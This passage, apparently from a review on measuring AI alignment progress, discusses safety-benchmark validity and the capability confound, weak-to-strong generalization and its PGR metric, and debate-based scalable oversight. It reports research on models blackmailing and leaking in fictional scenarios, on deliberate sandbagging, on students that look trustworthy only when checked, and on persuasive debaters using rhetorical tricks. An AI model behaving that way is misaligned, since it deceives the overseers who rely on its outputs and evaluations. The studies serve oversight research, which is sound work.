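Adding more measures may not remove confounding. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that short-term measures can be invalid surrogates even if they carry the treatment's whole effect, because something unobserved may influence both them and the outcome. Driven people, for example, may find work sooner and also keep it longer, so historical records would exaggerate how much an early job helps someone who found it only because of a programme. Similarly, an AI company's carefulness might lead its models both to do well on a safety test and to cause few incidents, even if raising the test score at a careless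 company would do nothing to prevent incidents there.

### Where the analogy with medicine breaks

In alignment, the treatment would be a training or oversight method, the short-term measures would be the indicators, and the outcome would be whether a system more capable than its overseers acts as intended. Cardiologists eventually counted deaths and found they had been wrong, but alignment researchers have no historical records of the outcome they care about, so any weights they give their indicators come from judgement.

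Comparability is also much harder to defend for AI models. The people in Riverside were not very different from those in San Diego, but a future model may differ from present ones in exactly the abilities that matter, such as hiding its intentions. Leike argues that the path to a trustworthy automated researcher is gradual. If he is right, comparability is easier to defend, because the relation between indicator and outcome has to hold only from one generation of models to the next. But researchers can no longer check that relation once models surpass their overseers, which is when checking it matters most.

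Researchers use several substitutes for the missing outcome.

Leike proposed *planted flaws* as a substitute, either in a piece of work or in a whole model. In an auditing game, for example, a team of investigators searches a model for a planted flaw. Software testers use the same idea to estimate how many bugs remain. Suppose reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted flaws and also find 20 natural ones. If natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, there are probably about 25 of them, with 5 still hidden. If reviewers catch only 40% of natural flaws, there are about 50, with 30 still hidden. Planted flaws can't show which assumption is right. They also give no information about kinds of fault that nobody has thought to plant.

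*Expert-checked tasks given to non-experts* imitate the position of people overseeing a more capable AI. The non-experts judge answers with help from an AI system, and experts then check their verdicts. GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, was partly meant for such experiments. They test real human judgement on questions with known answers, but a method that helps laypeople judge a chemist's answers may not help chemists judge those of a superhuman system. The AI helper may also have no reason to mislead anyone, unless the researchers instruct or train it to.

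Faults discovered after release are the closest thing alignment has to a final outcome, like deaths in a drug trial. A company could record each model's test scores before release and later compare them with the faults that users and investigators found. But this comparison counts only the faults that somebody noticed, so a model that concealed its faults well would look safe. Popular models also get more scrutiny, so more of their faults may be found. And if a company releases only models that pass its tests, it never learns how the rejected ones would have behaved, so it can't tell whether the tests separated good models from bad.

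Each substitute lacks something different, so an indicator that does well on all of them deserves more confidence than one that does very well only on planted flaws. But none of the substitutes involves a system more capable than every person who checks it.

### Is the indicator just measuring capability?

Even a valid measure of how well a model behaves may be a poor measure of what alignment research has achieved. More capable models tend to do better at almost everything, so a safety score can rise simply because a company trained a bigger model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting such gains as progress on safety, whether or not anyone means to mislead.

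They first built a capabilities score from the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it was its capabilities score.

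Next, Ren and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where higher scores meant safer models. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean little relation. They counted any correlation below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average.

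| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (QuALITY, used in oversight experiments) | 0.89 |
| Recognising what is morally acceptable (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people or AI judges prefer (MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena) | 0.79 and 0.62 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA, used in oversight experiments) | 0.78 |
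| Avoiding social bias (three benchmarks) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round safety training (three methods) | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Avoiding sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons (three areas) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Verbal arguments were a poor way to predict which ones would. For example, knowing what is right correlated strongly with capability, while sycophancy got worse as models became more capable.

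An indicator's formula can matter as much as its topic. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. In chat models, a direct measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, while the Brier score, a common alternative, had a correlation of 0.96. The Brier score adds the squared calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A model that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is always 95% sure and right 90% of the time is overconfident but has a better score of about 0.09, since lower is better.

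The obvious objection is that a benchmark can track capability and still measure something that safety requires. An exam for surgeons probably correlates with general intelligence, but a hospital would still want its surgeons to pass. Similarly, a model that can't tell right from wrong can't be relied on to do what is right. Ren and colleagues largely accept this. They write that if a benchmark captures a property people want and tracks capability, more capable models will probably have more of that property anyway. They conclude that safety researchers should then work on something else.

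A high safety score can count as evidence that a new model is safer in some respect, even if the score is high because the model is more capable. It counts as evidence that alignment research is succeeding only if someone shows that the research improved the score of a model whose capability stayed the same. Ren and colleagues note that researchers have tried to make such comparisons the norm, but that the norm tends to weaken once a metric becomes popular. They add that greater capability can raise some safety scores and overall risk at the same time, since more capable models also know more about weapons.

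Ren and colleagues' findings on scalable oversight support a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. They classify GPQA and QuALITY as scalable oversight benchmarks, but they measured how accurately models answered the questions on their own, not how much an oversight method helps a weaker judge, which is what such research is supposed to improve. They also acknowledge that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. A benchmark that assigned random scores would have a correlation near zero.

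### Later audits of safety benchmarks

Wang and colleagues tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which act through tools instead of only answering questions, and compared the results with the models' general knowledge. Models with more knowledge tended to succeed more often at ordinary tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but they also tended to blackmail and leak more in fictional scenarios (−0.44 between knowledge and good behaviour). Knowledge had almost no relation to resisting jailbreaks (0.08). With about 40 models, the correlations for good behaviour and jailbreak resistance became −0.16 and 0.34, although chance could explain the changes. Capability is therefore a confound whose size, and even direction, depends on what researchers measure and which models they include.

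R-Judge, one of the four benchmarks, shows how a score can reward a model for giving the same answer every time. It asks models to label records of an agent's actions safe or unsafe, and about 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. A model that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.527 on the first and 1 on the second, for an F1 of 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

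A model can also score as safe because it lacks capability. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with little knowledge of science, scored as the safest of 18 models, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. A developer choosing between models would reach opposite conclusions from the two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues don't regard this disagreement as proof that either is invalid, because the benchmarks test different behaviour, but it does rule out using either as a general measure of safety. AgentHarm did agree well with a separate jailbreak test (0.72 after adjusting for knowledge), which is convergent evidence that both measure willingness to help with harm.

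Small samples can also produce misleading correlations between indicators. Among the first seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between recognising harmless records on R-Judge and doing well on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

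*LPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of longer tasks for agents that operate computers, reports that models better at following instructions also tend to act more safely. Models with downloadable weights still took unsafe intermediate steps and relied on unchecked assumptions. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends reporting capability, behaviour under attack and company disclosure separately instead of merging them into one safety score. It also cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

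*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Only 79 of them (38%) based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, regulation or social standard. In 143 (68%), the model gave a single response, with no conversation or series of actions. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and advise treating the exact counts as indicative.

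Using an established framework doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is valid, and a benchmark without one may still be good. But unless someone states how the score relates to something outside the test, nobody can say what a better score is worth. Yu and colleagues describe a "proxy-of-a-proxy," in which designers reduce an abstract idea of safety to a set of prompts, then reduce the model's responses to a number. Halving a toxicity score, for example, doesn't necessarily halve the harm users experience.

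One proposal for making scores more meaningful is to multiply how often a model fails to refuse a kind of request by how often people make it. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those about hate or toxicity. Weighted by how common such requests are in a collection of real conversations, the estimated failure rates are about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate and toxicity. The weighted estimate still treats every answer that isn't a refusal as equally harmful.

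The high share of single-response tests is a particular problem when the target is an automated alignment researcher, which would work through long series of actions. It could do harm through a plan in which each step looks acceptable, and single-response tests can't detect such a plan.

### Can anyone measure degrees of alignment at all?

LaCroix (2026) makes a more radical criticism in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. He argues that better benchmarks won't help with sufficiently complex objectives, because measuring degrees of misalignment for them is "impossible in principle". On his account, measuring how far a system's objective is from the true one requires a formal statement of the true objective, and people train systems on proxies because they can't write one. If they could reliably measure the gap, they could use that measure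 to build a better proxy. Any attempt to benchmark alignment therefore assumes a solution to the problem it is supposed to measure. LaCroix allows that measurement may be feasible for simple, well-specified tasks.

Progress toward an objective can be measured without a formal statement of it, so the claim that measurement requires one is the weakest step in the argument. People built useful thermometers long before physicists understood what temperature was. The cardiologists had no formula for good health either, but they could count deaths. Similarly, a panel of people can often say which of two answers better serves a user's intentions, even if they can't define "better", and their verdicts on a random sample give an estimate of how often a model goes wrong.

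Someone with a reliable measure may not be able to turn it into a better proxy for training. An expert panel might need a week to judge a few hundred answers, which is enough to estimate an error rate but far too slow to train a model on millions of examples. Training a model on the measure could also make the measure unreliable, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

LaCroix's claim that a system is always aligned with somebody in particular is harder to answer. He argues that a system that serves its developer well may serve the people it affects badly. Defining alignment as acting as developers and users intend narrows the problem but doesn't remove it, because developers and users can want different things. When they do, there may be no single scale on which one model is more aligned than another. Researchers can still report separate measures for each group, and a model that does better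 on all of them is better aligned in a clear enough sense.

LaCroix's pessimism is also more convincing for systems whose work nobody can judge, because the panel's verdicts are unreliable there too. But this limit comes from people's present methods, and better oversight might reduce it. Until it does, he thinks deployment decisions have to depend on the balance of possible harms and benefits under uncertainty. Someone must then decide how much doubt is acceptable, and a company that would profit from a release may accept more than the people who would bear the harm.

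## What does the weak-to-strong gap measure?

Researchers can't yet study how people supervise an AI system more capable than they are, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), part of OpenAI's Superalignment work, tests how well a small model can supervise a large one. The small model stands in for the human overseer and the large one for the superhuman system. Because people already know the right answers to the tasks, researchers can check how much the large model learns from a less capable teacher.

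### Three training runs and one ratio

The experiment needs a set of questions with known answers and three training runs:

- *Weak teacher.* Researchers train a small model on the correct answers to half of the questions. It then labels the other half, making some mistakes.
- *Strong student.* They train a large model on the weak teacher's labels, mistakes included.
- *Strong ceiling.* They train a fresh copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its accuracy stands for what the large model can do on the task with proper supervision.

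They then test all three models on new questions and calculate the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5, so the weak labels closed half the gap. A student that matches the ceiling scores 1, one that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse than its teacher scores below 0.

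This design partly addresses Ren and colleagues' complaint that safety scores often rise just because models become more capable. If two training methods use the same teacher and student, the difference in PGR can't come from a more capable student.

The ratio is unstable when the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is small. With a teacher at 60% and a ceiling at 62%, a student at 61% scores 0.5. A one-point chance error in the student's accuracy would change that score to 0 or 1. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 60% is about 1.5 points. Giving all three models the same questions cancels only some of this noise.

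Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing models with a large performance gap. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where AI agents raised PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 on one dataset, Wen, Qiu and colleagues picked their pair partly for its substantial gap. That is sensible, but if Leike is right that AI developers can approach superhuman systems gradually, each generation will supervise one only slightly better than itself, and PGR is least reliable when the gap is small.

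A ratio also doesn't show the size of the improvement. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the same student on science questions with two different teachers. The first teacher got 64.7% right and its student 77.9%. The second got 83.8% right and its student 88.1%. The ceiling was 93.4% in both cases, so the PGRs are almost equal (0.46 and 0.45). But the first student scored 13 points higher than its teacher and still got 22% of the questions wrong, while the second scored 4 points higher and got 12% wrong. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the student would need the accuracies as well as the ratio.

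The ceiling depends on how well the strong model was trained on the correct answers. In the 60–70–80 example, if better training would have raised the ceiling to 90%, the true PGR is 0.33, not 0.5. Burns and colleagues faced a version of this problem when an extra training step improved both the student and the ceiling, and they used the higher ceiling.

PGR also measures the student's gain over its teacher, not over its own performance before training. In Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same large model with no training on the puzzles. PGR can therefore be positive even when the weak labels did harm. Suppose the teacher solves 20% of the puzzles, the large model solves 35% before training and 30% after, and the ceiling is 60%. PGR is then 0.25, despite the five-point drop.

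### The 2023 results

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict text. They tested the models on three kinds of tasks.

| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, turned into yes-or-no questions about ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | A "confidence loss", which raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 at the widest gap |
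| Chess puzzles, where the model must find the best move | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, and above 0.4 for some small gaps | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT, where the model predicts which of two responses a human rater preferred | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Training the student on the text of the conversations first, which added roughly 0.1 to 0.2 |

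The confidence loss trains the student partly on its own predictions. In the usual version, the training target is the average of the teacher's label and the student's current prediction, with the student's prediction rounded to 0% or 100%. Suppose the teacher gives an answer a 70% chance of being correct, but the student's prediction rounds to 0%. Plain training pulls the student towards 70%. With the confidence loss, the target is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 0% = 35%, which is below 50%, so the student can keep classifying the answer as wrong.

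The confidence loss helps if the student is right when it disagrees with its teacher. In the 2023 experiments, it worked best when the student was far more capable than the teacher, and it slightly hurt performance when the two were close. It can also fail when the gap is wide. When Lang and colleagues used GPT-2 to teach a 14-billion-parameter model on BoolQ, a reading test, the student trained with the confidence loss scored 62.2%, below its teacher's 64.9%.

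The reward modelling result was the worst of the three, and it matters most for alignment because companies use reward models to train assistants like ChatGPT. The "correct answers" in this task are just the preferences of human raters, so a PGR of 1 would mean that the weak teacher had fully replaced ordinary human feedback, the method OpenAI expected to fail for superhuman systems. Burns and colleagues concluded that this kind of training will probably scale poorly without further work.

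The trend also differs between tasks. As students got larger, plain PGR rose on the language benchmarks but fell on chess, and nobody has explained why. The direction of the trend is at least as important as the present level of PGR, because the target concerns students larger than anyone has trained.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their setting differs from people supervising superhuman AI. One difference is how easily the student can imitate its supervisor. A future model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, and might learn to give the answer its overseers expect. Before the experiment, the students had never had to predict what small models would say. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did.

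To test how much this mattered, the researchers made imitation trivial by adding the teacher's answer to the end of every question. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. This is an extreme test, since no overseer would write the expected answer into the question. But it shows that the high scores depended on the teacher being hard to imitate, which may not be true when a superhuman model learns from people.

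The other main difference is what they call *pretraining leakage*. The students were pretrained on a lot of human text, which probably contained many similar questions with good answers. No such text exists for superhuman answers, so a superhuman model's knowledge may be harder to draw out. As a partial check, they had AlexNet, an old image classifier, teach a newer image model pretrained without labels. PGR was still about 0.5.

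Students often improved at first and then got worse as they started learning their teachers' mistakes. On the language benchmarks, using the correct answers to decide when to stop training would have raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with training to the end. Burns and colleagues call this cheating and did not count the gain, but they checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development. To limit any resulting bias, they kept their largest model and about half of the language benchmarks out of that process.

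### Why a student can surpass its teacher

How much a student improves on its teacher depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes as well as how often it makes them. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of mistakes. When the mistakes were random, the student could not predict them and learned the underlying pattern, so it was much more accurate than its labels. When the student could reproduce the teacher's reasoning exactly, it learned the mistakes too and hardly improved on the teacher.

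Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, give this a mathematical form. Their main result has the structure

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + ε

where the misfit is how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's. The remainder ε disappears when the student predicts the average of all the teachers that could have led to it. Suppose many equally good teachers have an average squared error of 10, of which 6 comes from random differences between them and 4 from a mistake they all share. A student that learns their average has a misfit of 6 and an error of 10 − 6 = 4. It has removed the random part of the error and kept the shared part.

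Developers have to train the student to agree with the teacher because they have nothing else to train it on, but the student can outperform the teacher only where the two disagree.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the shared part of the error limits the student. It proves, for a simplified model, that the student first improves and then stalls at a level set by the teacher's bias. In the same model, a student without pretraining fails even with correct labels. The paper also tests hundreds of pretraining checkpoints from two families of language models. Early checkpoints failed to surpass their teachers, and later ones began to do so fairly abruptly. This supports the usual explanation that the teacher only indicates which of the student's existing abilities to use, rather than giving it new ones.

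On that explanation, the student must already have the right concept and find it *salient*, or prominent. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a method that uses no labels on a task designed to be impossible for it. The right answer was whichever of two poems mentioned the sun, but the model was told only to pick the better poem. It did no better than chance. Weak labels could in principle convey such a preference, but the student would then be learning it from the labels instead of using a concept it already found salient.

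These results suggest that human overseers' shared misconceptions are a bigger problem than their carelessness. A capable student may avoid copying scattered errors, but people's mistakes on hard, fuzzy tasks are systematic, and those are the mistakes a student is most likely to inherit.

Better training may not be enough to remove the gap. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) analyses two common approaches. One trains the strong model directly on weak labels. The other, *label refinement*, gives the strong model some weakly labelled examples and has it write better labels itself. In the paper's framework, the strong model can already respond in several ways, and the weak labels are distorted evidence of which one people want. If the labels are a beginner's attempts at algebra, for instance, people could want correct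 algebra or algebra as beginners do it. Refinement shifts the model towards the right interpretation but usually leaves some weight on the wrong one.

Somerstep and colleagues prove that neither approach converges on the target, even with unlimited data. They show that an idealised procedure does converge, so the data contain enough information, but they doubt the procedure is practical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Other theorists have proved that direct training on weak labels succeeds under different assumptions. The result therefore rules out a general guarantee, but is less informative about how large the remaining error will be for any particular model.

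### When the teacher meets unfamiliar questions

In the original experiment, the teacher learned from the same kind of questions that it later labelled. Overseers of superhuman systems will often face questions unlike any they have been trained on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, compare this to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. They trained a teacher on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 types of corruption, such as blur. For 11 of the 19, the student did worse than its teacher, so the PGR was negative. Students surpassed their teachers on clean photographs.

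Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several teachers and learns how much weight to give each while it trains the student. It starts with the questions on which all the teachers agree. Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN beat earlier methods by over 30% on unfamiliar data, and that it usually gave the most weight to the best teacher without seeing any correct answers. But agreement is a good starting point only if the teachers make different mistakes, because RAVEN otherwise starts by teaching the student the mistakes they share.

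*Spurious correlations* are patterns that go with the right answer in some data but not in general. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) shows mathematically that they add a source of error, separate from label noise, when groups appear in different proportions in training and testing.

Another approach is to ignore the teacher when the student knows better. Lang and colleagues train the student to estimate whether it knows the answer to a question. If it probably does, it learns from its own answer, and otherwise from a smoothed version of the teacher's label. Their results for one student show how much PGR depends on the task and the teacher:

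| Teacher and task | Teacher's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR, plain | PGR, confidence loss | PGR, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, science questions | 64.7% | 93.4% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9% | 89.9% | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA (common sense) | 67.2% | 89.7% | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B, science questions | 83.8% | 93.4% | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9% | 89.9% | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
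| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA (common sense) | 79.1% | 89.7% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

The selective method did best every time, but on BoolQ with GPT-2 it still recovered only 15% of the gap. It also needs correct answers from other datasets to train the student to recognize which questions it can answer. Lang and colleagues found that this ability carried over to new subjects and harder questions, but it is unknown whether it would carry over to questions that no person can answer.

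Ordinary benchmarks may also make such methods look better than they are. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added distractions that are common in real life to tests of methods closely related to weak-to-strong training. These methods use labels only for easy questions or no labels at all. When the prompt mentioned that someone agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, nearly all the methods tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth. The study did not test weak-to-strong training itself, but that training also relies on the right concept being more salient to the student model than competing concepts.

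### What a high score supports

When the gap is wide and the ceiling model is well trained, a high PGR is good evidence that a method drew out most of what correct labels would have. This evidence applies to the task and student tested, and to teachers who make the same kind of mistake. It is enough for choosing between training methods, and somewhat encouraging about people supervising superhuman systems.

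Nobody can calculate PGR outside the laboratory, because every term in it requires correct answers. Overseers can see how often the student disagrees with them, but that rate is hard to interpret. Suppose a teacher gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right and the student disagrees on 20% of them. The student is right 90% of the time if every disagreement corrects a mistake, but only 50% of the time if every disagreement introduces one. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures of this kind could go undetected until they cause a catastrophe.

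A few tasks come closer to the real situation because models do them better than people and the answers are still known. One is guessing a blogger's gender from their posts. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports that prompting a model with people's weak labels failed to bring out its full ability on this task. Burns and colleagues suggested having eight- and nine-year-olds supervise today's best models, to check whether human teachers produce results similar to those from small models.

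Burns and colleagues explicitly assume that pretrained models will be highly intelligent but won't have long-term goals, and so won't start out deceptive. PGR can't test this assumption, because a student that wanted to look trustworthy would have reason to answer well in an experiment where researchers know the answers.

*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) found that strong students could surpass their weak teachers on harmlessness while misbehaving on matters their teachers knew nothing about. This misbehavior increased as the capability gap widened, though according to the paper, mistakes in the teachers' labels might explain part of the pattern. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tested models trained to deliberately underperform, and found that weak supervision could restore their full performance, but only if the models couldn't distinguish training from real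 use.

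## What do scalable oversight results show?

Researchers in scalable oversight try to improve the supervisor, whereas in weak-to-strong training they accept a poor one and see how far the student can surpass it. A typical scalable oversight experiment has a *judge*, either a person or a weak AI model, and questions that the judge can't answer reliably. A stronger model helps the judge under fixed rules, called a *protocol*. If the judge gets 50% of the questions right alone and 65% with help, the protocol raises accuracy by 15 percentage points. This is a net gain, because a persuasive model can also talk a judge out of a correct answer.

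### Sandwiching

Tests in which non-experts work with AI help and experts check the results follow a procedure that the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. It is called *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups:

1. Researchers choose a task that experts can do and non-experts can't, and a model that knows more about it than the non-experts but makes mistakes.
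2. The non-experts do the task with the model's help and without the experts.
3. The experts score the results.
4. The researchers improve the protocol and repeat the experiment until the non-experts do as well as the experts.

People overseeing a superhuman system will have no experts to ask, which is why the experts take no part until the scoring.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early scalable oversight experiment, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered exam questions from many subjects and questions about long passages that they had too little time to read. Those who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or unaided people. The protocol was just a conversation, so the experiment mainly showed that researchers could already study scalable oversight with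 existing models.

### Debate and its baselines

Debate is meant to work even when a model would gain by misleading the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version in which two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one side can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge who can check only short steps could settle questions whose full solutions are far too long to check. Real debaters and judges make mistakes, so researchers have to test how much of this advantage remains in practice.

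Researchers usually compare debate with the judge's unaided answer and with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge may question the model. In many experiments, they assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Judges then do worse than in debate. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), human judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

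The consultancy baseline can overstate debate's advantage. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the early experiments, describes an AI judge that believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If half the consultants argue for the wrong answer, such a judge is right only 50% of the time, however capable the consultants are. If the consultants choose their own answers and 90% of those are right, the same judge is right 82% of the time. Some newer experiments therefore let the consultant choose which answer to defend.

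### Human judges

In the largest recent human study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate had modest success. The study tested 507 people on scientific and technological developments that few of them knew about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. About half started with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Each person chose between two specific statements, read a debate or consultancy exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

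Random guessing would have scored 50%, so more than half of the 16-point gain only brought the judges up to chance, and they still got over 40% of the questions wrong. With about a hundred people in each condition, the nine-point gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy could easily be luck. The research team also wrote the "true" and "false" statements, and no outside expert checked them.

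Combining judges' votes and sorting verdicts by confidence both look like useful additions. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Among individual judges who read a debate on the question itself, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those given with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100. An overseer could act on these high-confidence verdicts and send the rest for further checking, though only 28% of verdicts met that threshold.

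A debater trained to win may learn tactics that have nothing to do with the truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people judged debates about detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side's speeches used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side using the trick, whether or not that side was right, even though the story and its evidence stayed the same. Liu and colleagues had kept only speeches that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary debaters would use such tricks. But training selects arguments in much the same way, by rewarding whatever persuades the judge.

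Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Speaking order could explain the difference, but the order was fixed for each of the four stories, with the truthful side first in two and second in the other two. Those two pairs of stories may also have differed in difficulty.

Older experiments produced much larger gains by hiding information from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% and AI judges' from 48% to 76%. Training or selecting debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, as Irving and colleagues had hoped. But a judge who hasn't read the story learns a lot from any relevant quotation,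 and debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, so part of the gain came from debaters supplying missing facts. An overseer of a superhuman system may have all the facts and still be unable to work out what follows from them.

### AI judges

Companies would like AI models to do most of the judging, because training a model takes far more judgments than people can give. Results with AI judges depend heavily on the task and the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Google DeepMind researchers, covered reading, mathematics, code and logic. Debate generally beat consultancy when the consultant was assigned an answer to argue for. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was little better than having the judge answer alone.

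Carro and colleagues found the same unevenness in newer models. Debate raised the accuracy of one judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered that of another, Google's small Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of seven judges did no better than panels of three. When copies of one model discussed an answer, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. In panels of different models, they gave up wrong answers more often.

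In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate works. In their version, a strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second copy of that model says whether it agrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline is a form of consultancy in which the proposer defends its own answer and no model has to argue for something false. They measured gains in points of macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

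| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked the work itself, in consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
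| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the others, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge often summarised what it had read instead of checking it. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't tell which condition matters more, or whether general ability explains both. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), their update that adds mathematics, reports that debate helps only when the judge is above a certain level of ability.

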